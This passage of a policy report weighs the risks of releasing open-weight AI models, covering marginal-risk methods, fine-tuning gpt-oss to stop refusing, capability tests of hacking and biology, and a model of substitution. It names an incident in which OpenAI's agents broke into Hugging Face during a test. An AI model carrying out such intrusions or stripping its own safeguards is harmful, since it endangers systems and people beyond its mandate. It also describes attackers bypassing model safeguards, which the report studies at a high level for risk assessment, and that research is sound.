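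Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would rely on product liability instead of an approval regime. Developers would pay for the harm their products cause but could release them without certification. But liability takes effect only after the harm, when it is too late to recall the weights. According to Tse and colleagues, it is also unclear who is responsible when someone modifies an open model and uses it to do damage. A start-up whose model contributed to a catastrophe would probably go bankrupt long before it had paid for the harm.

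## How to measure the risk that a release adds

Thinking Machines based its decision to release its Inkling models on a judgement about marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out a six-step method for making such judgements in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They wanted to explain why researchers studying the same danger kept reaching opposite conclusions.

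Some of the 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, such as Meta and Hugging Face, but the paper's method doesn't always favour openness.

### The six steps, applied to one harm

One of the harms they worked through is the use of software to turn photographs of people into sexual images without their consent.

1. **The threat.** The researcher specifies who would do what, and with what resources. Here, individuals and online groups make images of people they know or of public figures.
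2. **Existing risk.** People had used Photoshop for this for years. A single bot on the messaging app Telegram, using older techniques, produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women.
3. **Existing defences.** Social media platforms can remove the images, and a non-profit called Stop NCII coordinates removals between them. The software itself had already spread too widely to control.
4. **Evidence of added risk.** Open image models made it much easier for people without editing skills to produce images of a specific person. Several documented cases had already caused harm. Developers of closed models can enforce guardrails against this, but users of open models can easily get around them.
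5. **Ease of defence.** Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, so nobody can stop them from spreading. Authorities can still act against people who distribute the images, or versions of a model made specially to produce them.
6. **Uncertainty and assumptions.** Offenders may move to small or encrypted platforms, where new laws might have little effect.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added considerable risk here and that defence looked hard. They concluded the opposite about automated searches for software weaknesses. Attackers had long had tools for this, defenders could run the same tools on their own systems first, and the team knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded in using open models for it. Developers can't recall an open model after release in either case, so irreversibility alone doesn't determine how much risk a release adds.

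The conclusion about software weaknesses depended on the assumption that the balance between attackers and defenders would not change dramatically as models improved. Stating such assumptions lets later readers see when to redo an assessment. This one needs redoing because hacking with AI has progressed rapidly for almost three years.

The method also covers only part of a release decision. It offers no way to weigh the added risk against the added benefits, and it can't account for dangers nobody has thought of. Kapoor and colleagues also left out scenarios in which AI systems take over, which they considered speculative.

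### What the early studies left out

Kapoor and colleagues applied the six steps to seven earlier studies, each about a different kind of misuse, and found six of them incomplete. All seven described a threat, at least in part. But the studies of phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons gave no evidence of marginal risk, and four of the seven didn't discuss their uncertainties and assumptions. On their own, these studies couldn't show that open models had made society less safe, though they weren't necessarily wrong.

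Researchers have since filled some of the gaps. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to first estimate the risk of an attack carried out without language models, using historical frequencies, incident reports and expert review, and then estimate how much a model adds. This works less well for loss of control, because that risk doesn't exist without AI and so has no baseline. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) models how long different groups would take to find a substitute if a developer withheld a model. But Tse and colleagues report that most current evaluations don't systematically compare models with existing tools and proprietary models.

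### OpenAI's worst-case test

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, which Bengio and colleagues count as its first open-weight release since GPT-2 in 2019. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the larger of its two versions (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). Developers of other open models had reported how often their models refused unsafe requests, but that figure is of limited use for an open-weight model because an attacker can retrain the model.

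The team imagined an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could retrain gpt-oss but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They then fine-tuned the model as such an attacker might, training one version to stop refusing and others to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking.

The team compared the results with those of two kinds of model. Three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, represented what an attacker could already download. OpenAI's closed model o3 represented what an attacker might get by tricking a hosted model, so for biology the team used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse. OpenAI had also judged o3 to be below "High", a danger level in its safety policy. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

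| Retrained gpt-oss | Compared with o3 | Compared with existing open models |
|---|---|---|
| **Biology** | One point better on one of four main benchmarks, worse on the other three; similar on average in four tests run with the non-profit SecureBio | Generally the best, often by a small margin |
| **Hacking** | No better on any test | No comparison |

On most of the main biology benchmarks, an existing open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss before retraining. In the hacking tests that simulated whole networks, every model scored zero without hints. The team concluded that the release might slightly increase biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

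Wallace and colleagues retrained only their own model, so they probably underestimated what the rival open models could do and overestimated what gpt-oss added. That choice was cautious, but others may have led them to underestimate the danger. Their training data were fairly small, their software tools were simple, and most of the tests used harmless stand-ins for steps in an attack. They also treated test scores as the only difference between models, although an attacker might care just as much about how easy a model is to run.

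Of the evidence the six steps call for, the study provides some on added capability but very little on defences. Its hacking scores are long out of date, but its basic design is still useful for any developer who plans to release weights, because it tests the model an attacker could make as well as the one the developer publishes.

### How small increases add up

Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of open releases could push risk to a high or critical level even if no single release stood out. Bengio and colleagues raise the same objection to marginal risk as a measure in general, arguing that each increase may look acceptable while the total becomes substantial.

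Suppose, using invented numbers, that developers release ten models in succession, each raising total risk by 5% over the level after the previous release. A rule forbids any release that raises total risk by more than 10%, so every release passes. But the increases compound, so total risk ends up about 63% above its original level (1.05<sup>10</sup> ≈ 1.63). After 15 releases it would have more than doubled. If each release raised risk by the full 10%, ten releases would multiply it by about 2.6.

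Risk doesn't have to accumulate like this. A model that only matches an earlier one may add almost no risk. Defences may also improve between releases. If they reduced total risk by 5% after each release in the example, the total would end up about 2.5% lower than it started. Someone who only compares each model with the last one can't tell which of these is happening.

### Compared with what?

The added risk that a researcher measures depends heavily on the baseline, the situation with which they compare the new model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates baselines without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from those that include the most dangerous models already available. It reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which kind they used.

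| Baseline | What the comparison measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The internet and other tools, without modern AI | What AI has added in total | It can blame a new model for risk that older models created |
| Existing open models | What a release adds for people who can already download a model | The baseline rises with every more dangerous release |
| Closed models | What a release adds for people who can already use a hosted model | A closed model's developer can monitor users and withdraw it, so equal capability doesn't mean equal risk |

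The gpt-oss study shows how much the choice of baseline matters. The model added little biological capability compared with other open models. The increase might have been much larger compared with an ordinary search engine, but the team didn't make that comparison. It also compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model. gpt-oss would presumably have looked less dangerous beside ChatGPT Agent, another closed model, which OpenAI was already treating as "High" in biology.

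Comparisons with closed models can also overstate the risk that an open release adds if they assume hosted access is safe. Kapoor and colleagues warn against this assumption because hosted safeguards sometimes fail. A fair comparison would include both the chance that an attacker gets past those safeguards and the developer's ability to respond afterwards. It would also consider the gap between open and closed models, which changes with each release.

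*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that comparisons with other models can be useful but says they should not be the only test. It calls judging each open release against the previous one "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy".

### "Others have already released it"

In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks referred to this kind of comparison in them, explicitly or implicitly. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

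OpenAI's version, for example, let the company relax its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI had to confirm the facts rigorously, judge that overall risk wouldn't rise meaningfully, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival.

Withholding a model may achieve little if criminals can already download an equally useful one. Williams and colleagues point out that this holds only if criminals know about the other model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. They doubt the first two conditions and think the third is unlikely to hold, because models with different strengths can do more harm together than either can alone. A release can also add accidents. If one model gives bad medical advice, a second with the same fault will harm more people because more people will be using a faulty model.

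A company also has to know how capable a rival's model is and how well the rival's safeguards work. It can test an open-weight model directly, but rivals may keep some of their safeguards secret, and companies have trouble assessing even their own.

Under Meta's framework, a model reached the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophe would not occur without that particular model. If two models could each make the same attack possible, on a literal reading neither would qualify, because the attacker could use the other.

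Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who has been employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have developed cancer anyway. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for a harm they all helped to cause.

*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, objects that marginal risk has become an institution that justifies unacceptable risks. This is too harsh on the method as a whole, but it is a fair criticism of using rivals' risks as an excuse. Suppose three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe (another invented figure). The chance of at least one catastrophe is 96% with the first two developers and 99.2% with all three. The third can truthfully say it adds only 3.2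 percentage points, even though its own system is extremely dangerous. If each developer had a 1% chance instead, the second would almost double the total risk. The excuse therefore works best when the existing risk is already high, which is when people should be least willing to accept it.

### Fixed baselines and limits on total risk

One remedy is to compare every model with the same fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2023. Another is a rule from European transport regulation, known by its French initials GAMAB, that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. A government could also limit total risk directly. The table applies each rule to the invented example of ten releases.

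| Rule | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| At most 10% more risk than after the previous release | All ten pass, and risk rises by 63% | Small increases add up |
| At most 10% more risk than at the start | The first passes, but the second would bring the increase to 10.25% | It can block a later model that adds very little |
| No more risk than already exists | None passes, and risk stays the same | The existing level may already be too high |
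| Total risk below a set level | Depends on how high risk was at the start | Nobody can measure total risk reliably |

A fixed baseline shows how risk accumulates across releases, but it can lead to rules that achieve little. Suppose someone has already released a model that exceeds the limit. An equally risky second model would also fail, but blocking it would deprive people of its benefits and leave the first model in circulation. Fixed baselines probably also become harder to use over time, because researchers would have to reconstruct how well people performed with the tools of 2023, while the defences that an attacker faces keep changing.

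A limit on total risk takes into account the starting level of risk, which a percentage increase leaves out. In the example, a 63% increase may not matter much if the chance of a catastrophe started at one in a million, but it is alarming if the chance started at 1%. Other industries use such limits. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), US aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing at most once in a billion flight hours. Britain's nuclear industry treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable.

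AI developers can't yet calculate comparable figures, because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances. Someone would also have to divide up a shared limit. If the limit allowed only a little more risk, the first developer to publish could use all of it, which would reward developers for rushing.

Most developers therefore use capability thresholds, such as OpenAI's "High" level, as a substitute. Researchers can test whether a model has crossed one without estimating the probability of a catastrophe. Wallace and colleagues used this kind of threshold alongside their comparison with open models. Using both is better than using either alone, because a release that adds little risk beyond existing open models could still fail the threshold test if the model is too dangerous in itself.

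A risk threshold may depend on a baseline that changes over time. OpenAI's definition of "High" in biology refers to "counterfactual" help for novices, meaning help beyond what they could get otherwise. If what they could get otherwise includes help from existing open models, the baseline rises as those models improve, and new models could become more capable without ever reaching the threshold. Microsoft's framework explicitly included currently available open-weight models in its comparison. A developer can prevent this problem by comparing new models with what was available on a date fixed in advance.

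*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines* recommends that developers state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. For open-weight models, that reduction would have to come mainly from better defences, because blocking the next release doesn't affect the models people have already downloaded.

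## What has been measured for cyberattacks and biological weapons

Researchers can use three kinds of measurement to estimate the risk of releasing a model. Capability tests show how well a model does a task alone, uplift trials show how much it helps people, and incident records show what attackers have done. These measurements can support different conclusions. A model may do well on a difficult test and still be little help to a beginner, or fail the test and still be useful to criminals who only need something cheap.

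For hacking, most of the evidence comes from capability tests and, since the autumn of 2026, from incidents. For biological weapons, it comes from capability tests and trials with people.

### How far open models lag at hacking

In July 2026 AISI published its first public estimate of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones at hacking. AISI used 70 narrow tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as finding a weakness in a program or breaking flawed encryption. Eighteen tasks suit someone with a technical background but little security knowledge, 25 suit someone with one to three years of security experience, 19 suit someone with three to ten years, and eight suit someone with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task.

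AISI also used a simulated company network of about 20 machines, called The Last Ones. A model has to complete 32 steps in sequence to finish the attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

AISI measured the lag by finding a closed model that did about as well as the open one and counting the months between their releases. On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2, the best open model at the time, matched closed models released four months earlier. On the network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months. Its internal tests had found a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

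The new range applies only to the best open model. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the narrow tasks, but on the network it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been at the frontier for hacking. Both open models, especially DeepSeek V4-Pro, were also much cheaper than the closed models they matched on the narrow tasks.

AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. But the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-run company. When a model got stuck, AISI couldn't tell whether it lacked the skill for the next step or had lost track of a long plan. AISI also has fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks, so it considers the seven-month figure weaker evidence than the four-month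 one. Neither figure applies to other capabilities, such as biology.

A lag in months is hard to interpret without knowing how fast models improve. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, the length of the hacking tasks that models could complete unaided doubled at least every eight months. At a doubling every eight months, a model four to seven months behind could handle tasks about 55% to 70% as long as the best model could. At a doubling every four months, the same lag would mean tasks about 30% to 50% as long. If progress speeds up, open models' lag in months can therefore shrink while the gap in ability grows.

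### Kimi K3 and the moving frontier

Later in July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3 shortly before its weights were due to be released. CAISI (2026) published the results from the same simulated network and from ExploitBench, a set of 41 real weaknesses in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. ExploitBench gives a model a known weakness and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. At the highest level, the model can run any code on the target. The exact percentages in the table come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

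| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% on average |
| Weaknesses exploited at the highest level, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Step reached on the network, out of 32 | 11 on average | 17 on average | 28.5 on average |
| Complete attacks on the network, out of ten runs | None reported | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best |

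On these figures, Kimi K3 was clearly the best open model but also clearly behind the American ones. However, the institutes turned off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their maximum capabilities, whereas Kimi K3 attempted the attacks with its own safeguards in place. For a criminal who can't get past the safeguards of a hosted American model, the practical gap would be smaller than the one in the table. CAISI calls the results preliminary because the two institutes ran only a selection of their usual tests.

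AISI reports that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model, became the first to complete the simulated attack. Kimi K3 completed it about three months later, in July, but had not caught up at completing it reliably or at fully exploiting a weakness in Chrome's software.

The security company Irregular also found mixed results. Kimi K3 kept track of long attacks and recovered from mistakes much better than earlier open models. But *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that it solved none of Irregular's harder challenges, though it made progress on them. Not every earlier open release had improved this much. After Moonshot released an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, in November 2025, CAISI found it only modestly better at hacking than DeepSeek V3.1.

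The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 is weaker at hacking than at other work because Moonshot distilled it from Claude. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would see few good examples of hacking. If so, safeguards on closed models would also slow the spread of dangerous skills to open ones. But this explanation is speculative and relies on an accusation Moonshot denies. Moonshot may simply have put less effort into training its model to hack.

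The most capable closed models have improved greatly since then. On 1 December AISI reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, that these two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated network in every completed run. The network was hardened and contained no deliberate way in, but it had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published the same day, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told all organisations to reconsider their risks.

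If open models stayed four to seven months behind, one would match GPT-6.2 Astra by about the middle of 2027. That is an extrapolation, and AISI had warned in July that its measurements couldn't show whether open models would repeat even the jumps closed models made in April.

### What attackers have used

On 24 November 2026 the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Its post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), is about software that lets an AI model plan and carry out an attack with little human help. Security testers originally used such programs to check their own defences. According to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026), the most prominent program, Artex, was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups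 use it.

The NCSC attributed the low cost of these attacks to the programs, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell access to hosted models without permission, so their customers are misusing closed models. The NCSC didn't estimate how many attacks used each source. Its account is good evidence that attackers use open models, but it doesn't show that open models caused most of the rise or that the attacks would have stopped without them. The intrusion at Hugging Face in July belongs in neither group of attacks, because OpenAI's own agents carried it out during a test.

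Better records might not soon show how often attackers use hosted models rather than private copies. A company under attack sees commands arriving on its network but often can't tell which model wrote them. The developer of a hosted model may have logs that connect an account to an attack, but only the attacker has logs of a private copy. A list of confirmed cases would therefore probably overstate the share of attacks that used hosted models.

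The attacks were not sophisticated. According to the NCSC, they exploited only familiar weaknesses, the tools gave attackers nothing that a typical attacker couldn't already get, and good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. It still described the programs as "an uplift in capability", because they work faster than people, search more thoroughly, learn from failure immediately and cost little to run on a large scale. They are easy to detect, at least for now.

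The AISI and CAISI tests mainly measure how difficult an attack a model can complete. Someone who wants to try a forgotten password on thousands of networks poses a different danger, because they need a cheap model more than a highly capable one. For such attacks, it matters little that the best open model is several months behind the frontier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro's price may matter more than its score on these tests.

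The size of the rise is unclear because the NCSC published no count with its warning. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that, three weeks before the warning, officials had said AI was helping companies find far more weaknesses, but experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in attackers exploiting them. Both statements can be true, since AI-assisted attacks may have risen sharply from a low level or replaced attacks that people would otherwise have carried out by hand. Without figures for all attacks, nobody can tell how much AI has added.

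### Biology: from null results to beating the experts

Researchers have no comparable set of incidents for biological weapons, so they have relied on tests and trials. The early trials found little effect from using language models. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest of the research organisation RAND had 36 experts, students and novices plan an attack on paper, some with a language model and some with only the internet. Plans made with one model scored slightly worse than the internet-only plans, and plans made with another scored slightly better. Neither difference was statistically significant, so chance could easily explain them. The participants used ordinary versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help.

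OpenAI removed that obstacle in its own trial, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), by using a version of GPT-4 that refused less. Fifty biologists with doctorates and 50 students took part, and the comparison groups again used only the internet. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with the model scored 0.88 points higher than those without it and students scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. Both studies tested models from 2023, and neither tested practical work.

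By 2025 models were outscoring experts on written tests. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about problems virologists face in the laboratory, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists, even on questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). On AISI's open-ended biology questions, people with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38%, and models surpassed that score in early 2024.

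These results were about models' knowledge, and AISI also tested whether beginners could use it. It asked people without a scientific background to write a protocol, meaning step-by-step instructions for laboratory work. Those who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those who had only the internet. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this doesn't mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded (an invented figure), about 34% of the other group would have. That is still a large difference, but someone would then have to carry out the protocol.

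### The same models on a screen and in a laboratory

Two trials published in February 2026 used models of roughly the same generation but got very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested biology tasks done on a computer, while *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested novices in a real laboratory.

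| | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Work** | Questions and programming tasks, up to 13 hours each | Five practical tasks that model how a virus is made, over 39 four-hour sessions |
| **Novices** | 57 | 153 |
| **Comparison group** | Internet without language models | Internet without language models |
| **Main models** | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 | o3, Gemini 2.5, Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 for the last two weeks |
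| **Main result** | 4.16 times as accurate with models | 5.2% completed the three core tasks with models, 6.6% without |

Novices with models also beat experts without them on three of the four computer-based tests that had an expert comparison. But the models often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices weren't getting as much out of them as they could have. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The estimate of 4.16 has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 2.63 to 6.87. Only ten people did the six written tests, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47 typically did one programming task each.

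In the laboratory, four of the 77 people with models succeeded on the main measure, compared with five of the 76 without models (the internet group). Two more successes would have put the model group ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%, respectively, so they had far fewer successes than they needed. They later calculated that, at the internet group's success rate, their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial therefore can't exclude a doubling, though it makes a very large effect unlikely.

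Other results from the laboratory favoured the models. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 intermediate steps, and the model group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. In the task of keeping cells alive, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and did so about six days sooner. Combining all five tasks, the researchers estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean the models made success less likely, to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the result they had planned to report.

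### Why the laboratory result may not last

Tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire by doing something or watching others do it, may explain the difference between results on a computer and in the laboratory. Both groups in Hong's trial rated YouTube the most helpful resource, above any single model. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped them. If practical skill was the main obstacle, better models might not help novices much.

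SecureBio, a non-profit that also took part in the computer-based trial, examined this explanation with RAND in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). They went through the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks from one of the five tasks. Before starting the practical work, participants had to make some choices that a computer could have made for them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having chosen correctly. Rodriguez and colleagues checked what people used in their final attempt and reduced the number to 29. Twelve people completed the task, which is 21% of the 56 but 41% of the 29. Bad advice had therefore accounted for part of what looked like a lack of practical skill.

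The 41% may be too high as an estimate of what other novices could achieve, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. But the figure still weakens the claim that the null result was due only to novices' lack of hands-on skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift, but they base this on testing the newer models' advice, not on watching novices follow it.

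SecureBio had already argued in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) that governments should not rely on inexperience as a defence, because the simplest ways to misuse biology need only basic laboratory skills. This is compatible with the trial, in which few novices acquired even the skills they needed in eight weeks, but it means that the trial is poor evidence about people who already have some training.

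Newer models have been tested mostly without novices. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), leading AI agents matched or beat experts at biology tasks that also require programming, though the comparison included only a few experts. An older OpenAI model, o4-mini-high, also wrote instructions that a laboratory robot used to assemble DNA successfully. If robots can do some of the practical work, an attacker would need less manual skill but would need access to such a robot.

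Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) reports a test of 33 biologists with doctorate-level training. Those who had a model scored an average of 0.64 out of 1 for their written plans, compared with 0.37 for those who had only the internet. This was a significant gain for people who already knew a great deal, which the 2024 trials had not found. Even the best plans were not fully viable, though, and the test again assessed only written plans, so it can't show whether 2026 models would help anyone in a laboratory.

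The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) calls the evidence on laboratory work mixed and concludes that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. This fairly summarizes the trials with mid-2025 models, but the difference may not last, because part of it came from errors that newer models no longer make.

### What a null result can tell a developer

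The laboratory trial found a smaller effect than experts and experienced forecasters had expected. They had predicted that 27% of the model group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks. METR says that several of them lowered their estimates of current risk afterwards. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters also considered a future trial in which models made novices five times as successful. They thought the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high given that result. They evidently expected other obstacles to remain, such as obtaining materials, which the laboratory trial had provided.

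A null result can be useful, but it applies only to the models, people and tasks in the trial. The RAND result from 2024 didn't show what o3 could do a year later, and the result for o3 doesn't show what a model from the end of 2026 could do. Researchers can update test scores for each new model within days, but the scores don't show whether a person could turn the model's answers into a weapon.

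More participants would make a null result more informative, but even a very large study can have few participants for the question that matters most. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a study that recruited 527 teams of non-experts to compare an unreleased frontier model with the internet. The study had three experimental groups and covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If the teams were spread evenly, each group would have only about 44 teams for each kind of weapon, fewer than the 76 people in the smaller group of Hong's trial.

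Hong and colleagues chose no open-weight models, but their trial is still relevant to them. They turned off the filters that block dangerous requests, as anyone who runs an open-weight model privately can. In August 2025, while the trial was under way, OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss, which was close to o3 in biology in the company's own tests. The modest uplift that Hong's team found is therefore a reasonable first guess for the open models of that summer, but it is probably too low for those available now.

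A bigger problem for anyone deciding whether to publish weights today is that most of these trials compared a model with the internet alone, rather than with the best open model that people can already download. By contrast, Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that compared the company's new open-weight model, Beam, with Kimi K3. A small trial can easily miss a real difference, as the much larger laboratory trial showed, so finding no difference would be weak evidence that a release is safe.

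## Whether open release helps attackers or defenders more

The companies that signed the letter published by Nvidia in July think open weights help defenders. They argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need "models with comparable capabilities" to detect attacks, rehearse them and respond. Amodei disputes this in his Anthropic statement. He thinks it "at least as likely" that broad access helps attackers more. His main example is biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while countermeasures would take years.

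Both could be right, since the letter's claim here is about cybersecurity and Amodei's example is a pandemic. In either field, the balance depends mainly on whether attackers would get the capability anyway and how fast defenders can deploy a defence. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe included both factors in a 2020 paper on whether publishing AI research reduces misuse. Commey has since built them into a mathematical model.

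### Who would find a substitute anyway

If a developer withholds a model that is useful for both attack and defence, people can still steal the weights, distil a hosted model, buy access through a middleman or wait for a rival's release. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, have the means to do this, but many defenders, such as small companies and the volunteers who maintain software, don't. Opportunists would misuse the model if it were free and easy to use, but would make little effort to find a substitute.

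Commey gives each group an acquisition rate, λ, for how quickly it finds an adequate substitute. The average wait is 1/λ years, so a rate of 0.95 means a wait of about 1.05 years. The rate is constant, so a group that has searched for two years is no more likely to find a substitute in the next week than one that has just started. The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e<sup>−λt</sup>, where e is about 2.718.

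Now let q be the capability that the model gives a group. If the developer withholds the model, the group's expected capability after t years is q × (1 − e<sup>−λt</sup>), because the group has the capability only if it has found a substitute. If the developer releases the model, the group has all of q immediately. Subtracting one from the other gives what release adds:

q − q × (1 − e<sup>−λt</sup>) = q × e<sup>−λt</sup>

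A group's gain from release is the model's usefulness to that group multiplied by the chance that it would otherwise still lack the model. The table shows this gain after one year if the model is equally useful to everyone (q = 1). The rates are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

| Group | Rate (λ) | Average wait | Chance of a substitute within a year | Capability that release adds |
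|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 61% | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 50% | 0.50 |
| Opportunists | About 0 | Indefinite | About 0% | About 1.0 |

With these rates, release helps defenders more than sophisticated attackers, as the letter argues, because more of those attackers than defenders would have found a substitute anyway. But the results also support Amodei, because release helps opportunists most, who would otherwise have had nothing.

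Deciding which effect matters more requires a judgment about how much good or harm each group does with the capability. If defenders do as much good with each unit of capability as sophisticated attackers do harm, defenders come out ahead by 0.50 − 0.39 = 0.11. That lead disappears if opportunists do more than about 11% as much harm per unit as sophisticated attackers. This calculation leaves out the other benefits of openness and any irreversible harm.

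Defenders' lead over sophisticated attackers also depends heavily on the assumptions. It disappears if the model is about 28% more useful to those attackers than to defenders, and in Commey's main scenario it is already about 16% more useful. The lead also reverses if defenders find substitutes faster. With substitution rates of 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, release adds 0.82 to attackers and 0.22 to defenders. That could happen if developers readily gave defenders hosted access and kept attackers out. A hostile government, however, may already have an equally good model. Withholding the model then takes nothing from that government and may deprive defenders of a useful tool.

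The rate of zero for opportunists is hard to believe for hacking, because in July AISI put the best open models only four to seven months behind closed ones. Suppose a comparable open model appeared after six months on average. Everyone could download it, so every group's rate would be at least 2 a year, and release would add at most 0.14 to any group's capability after a year. It could still add as much as 0.37 after six months, so releasing the model would mostly bring the misuse forward. Commey's model doesn't represent this well, because it treats each group's search as independent, whereas a rival's release would make a comparable model available to every group on the same day. Not every developer can use this argument, since somebody has to publish the comparable model.

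### Four policies for the same model

Commey also compares four release policies by adding up their benefits and harms over time. The comparison covers 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, including the acquisition rates, the amount of opportunistic misuse and the size of irreversible losses.

| Policy | When it tends to be best | Share of combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access only | Misuse is severe, and sophisticated attackers are slow to find substitutes | 18.3% |
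| Selected defenders first, then open weights | Misuse is fairly high, but broad defensive use is valuable | 31.3% |
| Open weights with default safeguards | Misuse is moderate, especially if sophisticated attackers find substitutes quickly | 43.6% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | There is too little misuse for safeguards to be worth the inconvenience | 6.8% |

The shares depend on which ranges of inputs the computer searched, so 43.6% is not the probability that open weights with safeguards are the right choice. When Commey widened the ranges, the share for hosted access rose to 32.3%, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%. With narrower ranges, hosted access fell to 7.7%.

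The benefits of access and the risks of relying on a closed provider affected the ranking at least as much as the speed of finding substitutes did, so people could still disagree about the ranking even if λ were measured perfectly. The safeguarded policy also relies on default safeguards to deter opportunists, by 62% in the main scenario. That may be optimistic, because an opportunist can download a version from which someone more skilled has already removed the safeguards.

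### When a head start helps

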